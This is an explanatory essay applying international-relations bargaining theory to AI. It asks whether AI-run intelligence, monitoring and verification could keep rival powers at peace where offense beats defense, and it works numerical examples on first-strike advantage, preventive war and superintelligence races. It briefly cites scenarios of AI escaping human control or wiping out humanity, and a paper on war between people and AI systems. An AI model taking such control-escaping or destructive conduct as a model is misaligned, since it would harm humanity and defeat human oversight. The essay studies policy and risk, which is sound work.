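# AI-enabled transparency and verification as a substitute for defensive advantage

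## Why rivals fight and what an offensive advantage is

Political scientists have long suspected that wars break out more often when attacking is easier than defending. Stephen Van Evera argued in 1998 that war is more likely when conquest is easy. AI may make several kinds of attack cheaper at once, including hacking, engineered disease and swarms of tiny drones. If it does, and defenses do not keep up, the question is whether a world of several powers must end in war or in rule by whichever power wins. Writers on AI call rule by one power a singleton, meaning a single decision-making power at the top of the world order with no rival able to challenge it. A power would become a singleton by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep doing so.

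According to a leading account, states fight because of hidden information and promises that nobody can trust. AI systems that gather intelligence, check agreements and carry out commitments might fix both problems, and so keep the peace even among powers that could not stop each other's attacks. Whether that could work depends on how an offensive advantage affects rivals.

### The security dilemma

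*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that can make and enforce law. The security dilemma is that, under anarchy, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but Britain had no such option at sea. It needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy that large threatened every country with a coast to raid or trade to cut off. Two states that want only to keep what they have can therefore end up arming against each other, and sometimes fighting.

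Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully at equal cost. Offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. The second is whether the weapons and postures that protect a state look different from those used to attack.

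People who speak of an "offensive advantage" often run together three facts that can occur separately.

Attacking may cost less than defending. Jervis's test is whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If it must spend more, arms races follow, since every increase on one side requires a larger one on the other. But a lower cost of attack gives a state no reason to attack soon, because it may be just as likely to win a few months later.

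A country whose forces are already fixed may do better by attacking than by waiting to be attacked. A first-strike advantage is the increase in its chance of winning that comes from attacking before the other side does. Missiles in the open create this advantage even if neither country could occupy the other, because whoever fires first destroys the other's missiles before they launch. The advantage matters most in a crisis. In 1914 the armies of Europe believed that whoever moved first would disrupt the enemy's mobilization and gain a lead the enemy could not make up. The navies of the same countries, facing submarines, mines and coastal forts, expected no such advantage and prepared to defend.

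Finally, states may be unable to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A fortress can't be used to invade, but tanks can be used to lead an invasion or to stop one. When offensive and defensive weapons are visibly different, a peaceful state can show that it is peaceful, and a rival that starts buying offensive weapons gives warning. Jervis thought this could come close to abolishing the security dilemma even where offense is stronger, although aggression would remain possible. The worst of his four combinations is when offense has the advantage and offensive and defensive postures look alike. Europe's leaders believed they were in a similar situation before the First World War. Trenches and machine guns soon showed that they were wrong about offense, so much of the damage came from their mistaken belief that it had the advantage.

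### The bargaining range

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) asks why wars happen even though they cost both sides lives and money. Whatever settlement a war produces, both sides would have done better to adopt it beforehand and avoid those losses. Anarchy is not a sufficient explanation, because it leaves states free to use force but also free to agree to a settlement without fighting.

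Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a stake worth 1, such as a territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the war costs each side 0.1. Fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and B prefers any share above 0.3, which leaves A less than 0.7. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. These divisions form the bargaining range. In general, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs of war, so its width is the sum of those costs.

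The result needs only mild assumptions: that each side has some true chance of winning, that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide the stake or compensate each other for it. Fearon accepted that an indivisible stake, such as a throne, could logically cause a war, but he found this explanation unconvincing because states can pay each other or link one issue to another. Powell (2006) went further and argued that a bargaining range exists even when the stake is indivisible.

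An unjust border does not cause war by itself either. In the lectures *National Security Strategy*, the political scientist Slantchev (2014) worked through the case in which the existing division lies outside the range that both sides prefer to war. If A holds 0.8 in the example above, B is left with 0.2 and would rather fight for an expected 0.3. But A expects only 0.5 from fighting, so it will give up 0.1 or a little more to avoid a war, and the border moves peacefully.

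If easier conquest raises A's chance of winning to 0.95, the range shifts in A's favor. A will insist on at least 0.85, and B will hand over everything rather than fight. A peaceful deal still exists, but it may be B's surrender. Slantchev notes that even a side certain to lose keeps some leverage because it can still impose costs on the winner, but with costs of 0.1, that leverage is worth at most a tenth of the stake. The bargaining model explains how rivals avoid fighting, but it does not show that several independent powers will survive.

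Fearon also showed that the effect on war depends on the kind of offensive advantage. If attackers suffer smaller losses than defenders, the range of acceptable deals narrows, but deals within it remain as trustworthy as before. If battles end more often in total victory or total defeat, states that care most about survival may find war less attractive, and the range can widen. The advantage itself gives both sides a reason to distrust every deal only if attacking first improves a side's odds of winning.

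### Why deals fail

Fearon found two main reasons why rational leaders might miss a bargain that both prefer.

One reason rivals fight is private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or willingness to fight and the other does not. Suppose B has a secret weapon, or thinks A's army is worse than it is, and puts its own chance of winning at 0.7 while A puts it at 0.4. B now demands at least 0.6 and A still demands at least 0.5, so no division of 1 can satisfy both. Fearon followed the economist John Harsanyi in holding that two fully rational parties with the same evidence would reach the same estimate, so a rational disagreement must come from something only one of them knows. Sharing the evidence ought to end the disagreement, but each side gains from exaggerating its strength or concealing its plans, so talk alone persuades neither. An outside source of evidence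 that both sides believed could resolve it, and AI-run intelligence might provide one.

The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides want fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Fearon assumes here that the states know everything about each other, including their motives. They agree on the odds of winning and the range of deals both prefer to war, but still cannot settle because no court will hold them to the terms. His main cases are large first-strike advantages and expected shifts in power. An expected shift can lead to preventive war, which a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger. More information about strength does not help states that already agree about it. They need something that makes both sides keep the deal, or at least exposes a breach while the victim can still respond.

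Slantchev adds another cause of war, the cost of staying armed in peacetime. The simple model treats peace as free, but rivals pay every year for the forces that hold the border in place. Suppose that over the long run arms cost each side 0.12 in the running example. Peace is then worth 0.76 to the two sides together, while war is worth 0.8 if the winner can disarm afterward, so no division exists that both prefer to fighting. Easier conquest makes this more likely because an adequate defense then costs more. An agreement to limit arms would reduce that cost, provided each side could check that the other kept it.

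### Monitoring, verification and transparency

Monitoring means collecting information about what another party does, with or without its cooperation. Verification means using monitoring to judge whether a party keeps an agreement, whose terms must be specific enough to break. Analysts who count missile silos in satellite photographs are monitoring. If a treaty caps the number of silos, they can verify compliance by comparing their count with the cap. Monitoring and disclosure can create transparency, a condition in which each side sees the facts about the other that matter to its decisions.

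Unilateral monitoring uses satellites, intercepted messages, spies and public records, and requires no permission. The monitored party can hide from it but cannot stop it. Cooperative monitoring depends on access that the monitored party grants, such as on-site inspections, factory sensors, or AI chips that issue an attestation, a tamper-evident statement of what they have run. It can observe activity inside buildings, which satellites cannot, but it ends if the monitored party withdraws consent. It also creates a transparency-security trade-off, because the access that proves compliance may reveal secrets that help the monitor attack.

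### The substitution claim and its opponents

Strong defenses keep the peace partly by making attack unattractive and partly by making mistakes survivable. As Jervis observed, a state that no surprise attack can destroy has "a margin of time and error" and can wait to see what its rival does. The substitution claim is that transparency and verification could keep the peace where defenses are weak. It holds that even if attacking still takes fewer resources than defending, rivals can find a division inside the bargaining range and keep to it, provided that they can see each other's strength and would detect and answer a violation before the violator benefits. This does not require AI to make anyone harder to attack, but warning has to come well within the breakout time, which is how long a violator needs, from the start of cheating, to gain a decisive capability.

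Jervis partly supported the idea that transparency can substitute for defensive advantage. He wrote that when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to, inspection can ease the security dilemma by calming immediate fears and warning of coming dangers. He added that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that a rival will not turn aggressive later and acquire the means to act on it. He also described a case in which something other than defense had the same effect. Nobody can block a large nuclear attack, but if both sides have second-strike forces, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate, neither has a reason to attack first. He judged this equivalent to a world in which defense has the advantage. This precedent gives the substitution claim only limited support, because it relies on the certainty of punishment to restrain attackers, which information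 alone does not provide.

In July 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo said plainly that offense generally beats defense in AI-related matters. The remark came in an argument over *AI 2027*, a scenario he wrote with Scott Alexander and others, in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years and, in one ending, wipes out humanity with biological weapons. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had objected that the scenario gave new powers to the attacker and almost none to the defenders. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo (2025) disputed much of this but agreed that building one dominant AI power was not the only path. A reader asked whether he agreed because he thought defense could hold off offense. He replied that he did not, and that he wanted international coordination to govern the development of artificial general intelligence,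 which would be a "hegemon" only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. He thought there was a way to do this that was reasonably likely to work despite the advantage of offense.

Kokotajlo gave no mechanism there, and another participant, Noah Weinberger, pointed out that the Security Council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, can each veto whatever they dislike. This is a serious objection to the Council as a model, though two rivals could sign a treaty without it. Kokotajlo made a better argument by analogy in the same discussion. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because body armor for everyone is not feasible. People do live safely among neighbors who could kill them, but they rely on a police force, which anarchy lacks. The analogy therefore shows that people can be safe without armor, but not whether they can be safe without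 a ruler.

Vitalik Buterin (2025) had already taken the opposite view in *d/acc*, a January essay arguing that decentralized and democratic societies thrive when defense is easy. When defense is hard, he expects either a period of war of all against all that ends in "rule by the strongest", or someone who poses as a protector and stays in power permanently. He proposes speeding up technologies that protect people without giving a central authority more power. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) preferred to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". He argued that universal surveillance requires a hegemon to run it, and that a powerful AI could subvert top-down defenses and use them to attack.

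Buterin makes two separate claims, that coexistence is unlikely without good defenses and that good defenses are within reach. He mostly asserts the first. In the bargaining model, easy conquest leads to war only when combined with private information, a commitment problem or a ruinous cost of arming. His fear that the strongest will rule is harder to rebut, because in the model the weak can avoid war by giving up nearly everything. To support the second claim, he estimates that cleaner indoor air, instant detection of infection and stronger immunity might together cut the spread of airborne disease ten- to twentyfold, and he says that software developers with the best bug-finding AI could remove flaws before release.

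Buterin also sees a role for verification. He suggests that a treaty on the most advanced hardware is probably the least intrusive way to slow dangerous AI, and notes that the security technologies defenders need would also help to verify one. The engineer Eric Drexler links defense and verification more closely. His essay *Coercive Cooperation* proposes that rival powers use advanced AI to design and build defensive systems on a huge scale, and use verification to show each other that the systems are only defensive. In Jervis's terms, this would move them from the worst of the four worlds to the safest. Verification in this plan supports defensive advantage rather than replacing it, so the plan depends on defensive systems that nobody has yet built. Kokotajlo's claim is more demanding because it has to hold even if nobody can ever build such systems.

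## How a first-strike advantage or a shift in power leads to war

Learning more about a rival can make war more likely. In the 1930s Britain and France were unsure how much Hitler wanted, and they kept making concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, Britain became increasingly confident that nothing it was willing to give would be enough, and it went to war that September. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, takes this as evidence that missing information cannot explain every war. If it had caused this one, Britain would have met Hitler's demands once it knew what they were. Long civil wars are further evidence, because after a few years both sides usually understand each other's strength, tactics and resolve, yet they keep fighting.

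Hitler's misjudgment of Britain also complicates the case of 1939. Powell thinks Hitler would probably not have pressed Poland that spring had he known that Britain would stand firm. But Germany attacked Britain in 1940 after Britain had repeatedly refused to settle, so better information would probably have affected when the war began more than whether it did.

By contrast, a commitment problem, whether from a first-strike advantage or an expected shift in power, can lead to war even when both sides are fully informed.

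### Striking first

Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather both live in peace than risk death in a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Repeated dealings often keep people honest because a cheated partner can retaliate next time, but a gunslinger who is shot in the back may not survive to retaliate.

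The same reasoning gives an exact condition for peace. Suppose again that A and B dispute a stake worth 1. A wins with probability *f* if it strikes first and with probability *s* if B strikes first. Let *x* be A's share in peacetime.

- A expects *f* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from a surprise attack, so it keeps the peace only if *x* is at least *f* − *c*<sub>A</sub>.
- B wins with probability 1 − *s* if it attacks first, so it expects 1 − *s* − *c*<sub>B</sub>. It keeps the peace only if its own share, 1 − *x*, is at least that much, which means that *x* can be no more than *s* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

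Some value of *x* meets both requirements only if

*f* − *s* ≤ *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

The first-strike advantage, in other words, must not exceed the two sides' costs of war added together.

Suppose war costs each side 0.1, and A wins with probability 0.8 if it strikes first and 0.4 if B does. Striking first is then worth 0.7 to A and 0.5 to B, so A insists on at least 0.7, B will let A have no more than 0.5, and no division holds. Both would still prefer some divisions to a war in which neither caught the other off guard. If A's chance of winning such a war is 0.6, the war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, and a split of 0.6 to 0.4 leaves both better off. But A can expect 0.7 by attacking without notice, and B can expect 0.5, so the split does not hold even though both sides know all of these numbers.

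Reliable warning reduces the advantage of striking first, because a state that sees an attack coming can disperse its forces and put them on alert. Suppose warning on both sides brings A's chances of winning to 0.65 if it strikes first and 0.55 if B does. A now needs a share of at least 0.55 and B will concede up to 0.65, so neither side would prefer war to a division in that range.

Warning removes the advantage of surprise, but conquest may remain easy. If A wins with probability 0.95 when it strikes first and 0.9 when B does, the difference is small enough to allow peace, but B still has to give up at least 0.85 of the stake to avoid war.

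The warning also has to be accurate. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024), a survey of formal theories, notes that a state that must respond to an attack at once has no time to clear up a misunderstanding. A faulty early warning system could lead a country to fire its missiles because it wrongly believed a war had begun.

Their survey also describes how a first-strike advantage can cause war between states that would both rather have peace. In this model each side knows its own cost of attacking but not the other's. A few states have costs so low that they would attack whatever the other side did. States with slightly higher costs would prefer peace, but they attack because they fear the other side may be one of those few. That gives states with still higher costs a reason to attack, and so on. If costs vary enough from state to state, and no state's costs are so high that it would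 never attack, war is certain even when states that would attack regardless are very rare. Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap.

War is no longer certain in a variant of the model with monitoring, provided that aggressors are rare enough. In this variant, a state must mobilize before it can attack, and each side sees whether the other has mobilized. Some peaceful states then choose not to mobilize, though this leaves them at the mercy of any opponent that is an aggressor.

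First-strike advantages may not often cause wars by themselves. Fearon points out that Europe's leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. Striking first also hurt a country politically by making it look like the aggressor. He finds it more plausible that a first-strike advantage makes other causes of war more dangerous by narrowing the range of deals that will hold. In the example with warning, that range is half as wide as it would be without a first-strike advantage, so a smaller misjudgment can put a proposed deal outside it.

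### A shift in power

Preventive wars seem to be more common than preemptive ones, which states start because they expect an imminent attack. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The political scientist Levy adds that even an expected shift in power too small to put the rival ahead can weaken a state's bargaining position enough to make it use force.

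Suppose that A and B divide a stake worth 1 in every period, forever. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, so a gain next period counts for nine tenths of the same gain now, and receiving 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A wins a war with probability 0.6 if it fights now, but its chance will fall to 0.2 next period and stay there. War costs each side 0.1 per period. Its result is permanent, so if A fights now, its 0.6 chance of winning applies to the stake in every period. Fighting now is therefore worth (0.6 − 0.1) × 10 = 5 to A.

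To prevent an attack, B can offer A at most the whole stake, 1, this period. From next period on, B will win a war with probability 0.8, so it can secure 0.7 per period by fighting and will never accept less. That leaves A at most 0.3 per period, worth 0.9 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.7 today. The best peaceful offer is therefore worth 1 + 2.7 = 3.7 to A, which is less than A expects from attacking now, so A attacks.

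Both sides lose by fighting, since war leaves them with a combined value of 8 and peace would have given them 10. B would gladly promise A more than 0.3 per period in later years, but A has no reason to believe it, because B will have the power to take back the extra. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, and that this can lead it to attack even if it expects no later attack from its rival. Before the First World War, Russia might have wished to promise Austria and Germany that it would not use its growing strength to press too hard in the Balkans, but the promise would have been plainly unenforceable and so not worth making.

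In Powell's more general version, bargaining fails when the amount the rising side could secure by fighting grows by more than the surplus that peace creates. In the example, B could secure 3 by fighting today and 7 by fighting next period. That 7 is worth 6.3 today, so B's position improves by 3.3. The two sides could get 5 and 3 from war now, out of a total of 10, so the surplus from peace is 2. Since 3.3 is more than 2, no peaceful offer can work.

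He shows that a first-strike advantage works through the same mechanism. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which immediately shifts power toward the rival. Concessions can also shift power. Stalin seems to have thought he needed some tiny Finnish islands to defend Leningrad. In 1939 Finland refused to cede them, partly because the Finns expected him to use the advantage to demand more, and war followed. An arms agreement that requires one side to give up a source of strength first would raise the same fear.

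Now suppose that a verified agreement limits B's growth, so that A's chance falls only to 0.5. B could then secure 0.4 per period by fighting, which leaves up to 0.6 for A. Peace is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 6.4 to A, more than the 5 it can get from war. B also gains, because any peace under the limit is worth at least 3.6 to it, compared with 3 from war. Fearon noted that a rising state may therefore want to limit its own strength. He interpreted the old European custom of "compensation" in this way, since states that gained territory were expected to let others make matching gains.

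The limit can prevent war while still allowing some shift in power. With these numbers, A's chance of winning could fall to about 0.35 before A would prefer war. Even a fall to 0.2 need not lead to war if it happens in four steps of 0.1. B can then let A have the whole stake for four periods and 0.3 per period after that, which is worth about 5.4 to A, enough for A to prefer peace. Monitoring that slows a rise in power can therefore keep the peace even if it cannot stop the rise.

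Leaders have weighed preventive war and decided against it. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower considered attacking the Soviet Union before it built a large nuclear force. Eisenhower thought the United States could deter an attack, but he worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".

### Arming in the open

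The example takes B's rise as given, but a state often chooses to rise by building weapons, and transparency can do more in that case. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) finds that peace prevails when a state's decision to arm is perfectly visible. Suppose that B could cause the sudden shift in its favor by starting an arms program that takes one period to complete. If A sees the program begin, it attacks, and B is left with the 3 that war is worth to it today. B can get at least that much in peace without arming, so it does not start the program. If A cannot see the program, B has every reason to start it and present A with the finished weapons. A knows this and may attack without firm evidence that B is arming.

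This is the strongest support in the theory of commitment problems for the idea that transparency can keep the peace. But transparency works here because A would go to war over what it sees. It would do little good if A could not stop the program or would not dare to try.

The result also depends on B being able to choose whether to become more powerful. A country can decline to build a weapon, but it is very unlikely to agree to stop its economy from growing. Monteiro argues in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that growth alone rarely causes a large, rapid shift in power. AI may make economic growth harder to separate from arming, because the same data centers can serve an economy and an army.

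### Superintelligence as a shift in power

Some writers expect AI to produce the largest and fastest shift of all. Delaney (2025), in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's theory to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at almost every kind of thinking. He thinks it more likely than not that a country which developed it alone would go on to gain a decisive strategic advantage, by outgrowing everyone else, inventing new weapons or undermining its rivals' nuclear forces. Countries ordinarily keep their agreements in part because others can punish them with lost trade and broken alliances. Nobody could punish a country with a decisive advantage, so none of its earlier promises would bind it. Its rivals would foresee this and might attack before the system was finished. (Delaney calls this pre-emptive war. By the definitions above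 it is preventive.)

He thinks the danger comes entirely from the leading country's inability to guarantee that it would leave other countries independent and share the new wealth with them. If it could guarantee this, they would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war, so he does not think the system itself would make war worthwhile.

Two readers of the essay disputed its premises. One had studied the question and put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 percent, because it is so hard to reliably destroy a rival's ability to retaliate. The other expected superintelligence to look to other countries like a commercial product whose military uses grew slowly, more like the spread of computers than the arrival of nuclear weapons. The first objection implies a smaller shift in power and the second a slower one, and in the model either can be enough to prevent war. The percentages in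 both the essay and the replies are personal judgments, given without a derivation.

Fearon argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that advanced AI will give no country either a dependable disarming strike or a perfect defense against nuclear weapons. He reasons that the task is extremely complex, that nobody can rehearse it in real conditions, and that the defender can use decoys, random movements and other means of delivery. Even a country far ahead in AI, in his view, could not safely invade a nuclear power. In the same volume, the analyst Karl Mueller accepts that a disarming strike may be a fantasy but replies that leaders who believe a rival is close to this capability may attack to prevent it.

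Leaders may also underestimate superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers who have no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely but may also lead them to neglect the danger of losing control of the technology. It adds that the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so bombing the other's data centers would be gravely risky. In the earlier example, a higher cost of war favors peace. If each side's cost rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per period, fighting is worth only 1 to A, while the best peaceful offer is worth 7.3.

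Doubt about whether a dangerous shift in power is coming can keep the peace. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They find two obstacles. A country's conduct today is weak evidence of how it would behave with overwhelming power, when penalties that look severe now might be trivial to it. Its leaders and their aims can also change. If rivals were certain that a decisive advantage was coming, reassurance would be very hard. But they may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get it, or that Americans would abuse it. A government that gave each of these three conditions a 50% chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance of all three at one in eight, and modest reassurance might be enough to keep it from attacking.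 Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view of uncertainty in her chapter of the 2025 volume. She sees the long, ambiguous period before advanced AI arrives as the main danger, because governments will misjudge each other, and she thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. The two views concern different kinds of uncertainty. Doubt about whether superintelligence would be decisive lowers the expected loss from a shift in power, which discourages attack, but doubt about what a rival is doing inside its data centers creates the suspicion that leads states to war in Debs and Monteiro's model. Inspections would reduce that suspicion, but they might reveal that a rival is close to a decisive advantage. Delaney favors more transparency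 on balance but concedes that it could backfire in this way.

### Racing as a problem of trust

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against a US race to superintelligence using the premises of those who favor it. Advocates of racing assume that the first country with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. The paper does not defend either premise, but argues that if both are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and would have reason to attack it.

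They consider three ways in which the United States might escape that danger. Its rivals might not have grasped the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race to win. It might keep the project secret, which they think unlikely given the construction, energy, supply chains and staff involved. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, which would require a race so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Spying adds to the leader's risk, because rivals who can steal the research eliminate its lead, while those who cannot have more reason to use force.

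Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival might attack even a nuclear power's data centers if it thought it could keep a limited cyber or conventional attack from escalating. The rival would then expect less harm from war, which weakens the protection that nuclear weapons give. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about AI races in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict, although a game is evidence of how its players reason and only weak evidence of what governments would do.

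They conclude from these dangers that racing is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, both sides get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper prints these last two figures in reverse of the usual order. Read the usual way, they would make holding back best whatever the rival did.) If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, so verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

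That result depends on a country gaining little by racing alone. If the lone racer's payoff is *W*, the required level of trust is 1/(11 − *W*), which is one half when *W* is 9 and certainty when *W* is 10. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust is enough because each side would race even if it were sure that the other would not. Katzke and Futerman argue that the payoff is low because the race could lead to war, the racer could lose control of the system, or whoever controlled it could end democracy at home. A leader who thought those risks small and victory very valuable would face the prisoner's dilemma instead.

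In another of their examples, American leaders see a 10 percent chance that their own project would escape control and destroy humanity, and a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not. If they consider a Chinese success as bad as human extinction, they will race. Inspections would reverse this decision if they brought the estimated chance of a Chinese success below 10 percent, even if the leaders' values and the dangers of the technology stayed the same.

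In the earlier model, a treaty against building superintelligence would prevent the shift in power, rather than rely on the winner's restraint afterward. Katzke and Futerman expect it to need little enforcement, because the prospect of war might be enough to deter cheating. This works only if the other side notices the cheating in time, and they are optimistic that it would, since today's methods would require very large data centers that satellites can see. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), however, argues that a related proposal, which relies on threats to sabotage a rival's project, understates how hard it is to reliably observe another country's progress. Delaney writes that outsiders can estimate a data center's capacity but can hardly tell from afar which algorithms it is running or what the resulting systems can do. Data centers will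 also reveal less if developers learn to spread training across many sites or to manage with far less computing power.

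## What openness about strength and resolve can settle

Governments that cannot see inside each other's data centers have to guess how strong their rivals are. The dangerous error is mutual optimism, in which both sides expect to do so well in a war that no division of the stake would satisfy them both. If both sides underrate themselves instead, each will concede more than the other would have demanded, and they settle easily.

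Slantchev shows how much optimism it takes to cause a war. Suppose A has a weapon untested in battle. A wins a war with probability 0.8 if the weapon works and 0.4 if it fails, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the stake by fighting. A is 90 percent sure the weapon works, so it puts its chance of winning at 0.76 and demands at least 0.66 of the stake. B thinks there is only a 20 percent chance it works, so it puts A's chance of winning at 0.48 and will concede at most 0.58. They fight, but could have made a deal if both had known whether the weapon worked.

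Let *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>B</sub> be the probabilities that A and B give to the weapon working, and let *p*<sub>H</sub> and *p*<sub>L</sub> be A's chances of winning with and without it. War follows if

(*q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>B</sub>)(*p*<sub>H</sub> − *p*<sub>L</sub>) > *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

In the example, the left side is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and the right side is 0.2. Evidence can prevent this war without ending the disagreement. If a test made A 70 percent sure and B 30 percent sure, the left side would fall to 0.16 and a deal would be possible. But the more a weapon might matter, the smaller the disagreement that can cause a war. With these costs, A and B can differ by up to 50 percentage points about a weapon that would raise A's chance to 0.8 and still reach a deal, but by only 36 points about one that would raise it to 0.95.

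Battles eventually show whether the weapon works. If it does, A fares better than B expected, B lowers its demands, and the two can make peace while both still have armies. Openness would have to provide the same evidence before the war.

### Why states bluff and hide

B has no reason to believe A's own account of how good the weapon is, because a weak A would make the same claims as a strong one to get better terms. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice and that the listener cannot check. Evidence that a weak state could not fake is more persuasive. Military exercises can provide it, because badly trained troops perform badly in them.

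A strong state may not want to provide such evidence. In the autumn of 1950, after American-led forces had driven the North Korean army out of the South, the United States had to decide whether to invade the North. It did not want to fight China. American planes looked for Chinese troop movements, intelligence officers watched Beijing for preparations, and allies with contacts in China gave their own estimates. They found no sign that China would intervene, so the Americans went north. But China had secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into Korea. They marched only at night, and officers had orders to shoot any straggler who broke cover by day.

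Slantchev thinks the Americans would have stayed out of the North if they had seen this army. But China had no air force to protect it, and talks with Stalin about air cover had stalled. Showing the troops might have led the Americans to bomb them, so China chose surprise.

Talk can help when two sides want much the same thing. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, studied a version of the Hobbesian trap in which fear of a few aggressors drives peaceful states to arm. If aggressors are rare enough, talking first can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero. Rivals bargaining over territory share fewer interests, because one side's gain from a successful bluff is the other's loss.

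### What AI-run intelligence could find out

A government may want to know what forces its rival has now, what the rival will be able to do later, how much the rival would sacrifice to get its way (its resolve), and what the rival means to do with its power (its intentions).

Present forces are the easiest to observe because they leave physical traces. An army of 300,000 needs food, fuel and roads, and AI systems that searched satellite images and radio traffic around the clock would make a march like China's much harder to hide. Other forces, such as missile submarines, will probably stay hidden. *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'* (Sanchez, 2026) examined technologies that might expose these submarines and found that only AI analysis of passive sonar, which listens for a vessel's own noise, improved detection, and only gradually.

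Counting weapons also does not show how well they would perform. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Cold War navies. Soviet designers crowded missiles, guns and antennas onto the upper decks, while the Americans stored their missiles inside the hull. The American technology was far superior, but the Soviet ships looked more formidable.

The military value of AI is even harder to judge. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* is about war between people and AI systems, but several of its reasons for this difficulty also apply to two states armed with AI. A score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, can't be converted into a probability of victory. There is little record of wars fought mainly over computer networks. Even developers have limited insight into how their systems reach decisions, and a system may behave unexpectedly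 in conditions unlike those it was trained in.

Goldstein considers the reasonable objection that if strength is hard to measure, both sides may be equally unsure and still agree on each side's odds of winning. He answers that people and AI systems may analyze the same evidence differently, and that bluffing may have more effect when uncertainty is already high. Two governments that relied on different AI systems could also analyze the same evidence differently.

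Construction sites and chip orders partly reveal future AI capability. But a country can hide its control of computing power located abroad, and better algorithms get more out of the same chips, as the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage points out in his chapter of Kreps et al. (2025). Forecasts do not make up for this. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the year ended, and AI went on to solve one.

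When a rival tries to gauge a government's resolve, that government may not yet have decided whether it would fight. A spy who had read every British government file in 1938 could not have learned whether Britain would fight for Poland, because its leaders had not decided. Karl Mueller's chapter in the 2025 volume makes a similar point about sabotage of AI facilities. Some attacks would be too limited or ambiguous to bring nuclear retaliation, but he expects even the government that would have to retaliate to be uncertain of the threshold in advance.

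Intentions are no easier to establish. Historians who can read Germany's archives still disagree about its aims in 1914, and Baliga and Sjöström cite this debate to show how hard it is to discern true motives. Even knowing exactly what a government wants today would not remove Patell and Guest's worry that its leaders and their aims may change.

But hidden resolve is less of an obstacle to peace than hidden strength. Suppose everyone knows that A would win a war with probability 0.6, but neither side knows how much the other minds the costs of fighting. A mediator can propose giving A 0.6 of the stake. War would give A an expected 0.6 minus its costs, and B 0.4 minus its costs, so both prefer the proposal whatever those costs are. Baliga and Sjöström's survey reports that, if neither side gains by striking first, this procedure guarantees peace without a binding treaty. It can still fail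 if one side skips the mediator and makes a risky demand instead. Frederick the Great apparently expected no war when he invaded Austrian Silesia in 1740, but the invasion started one.

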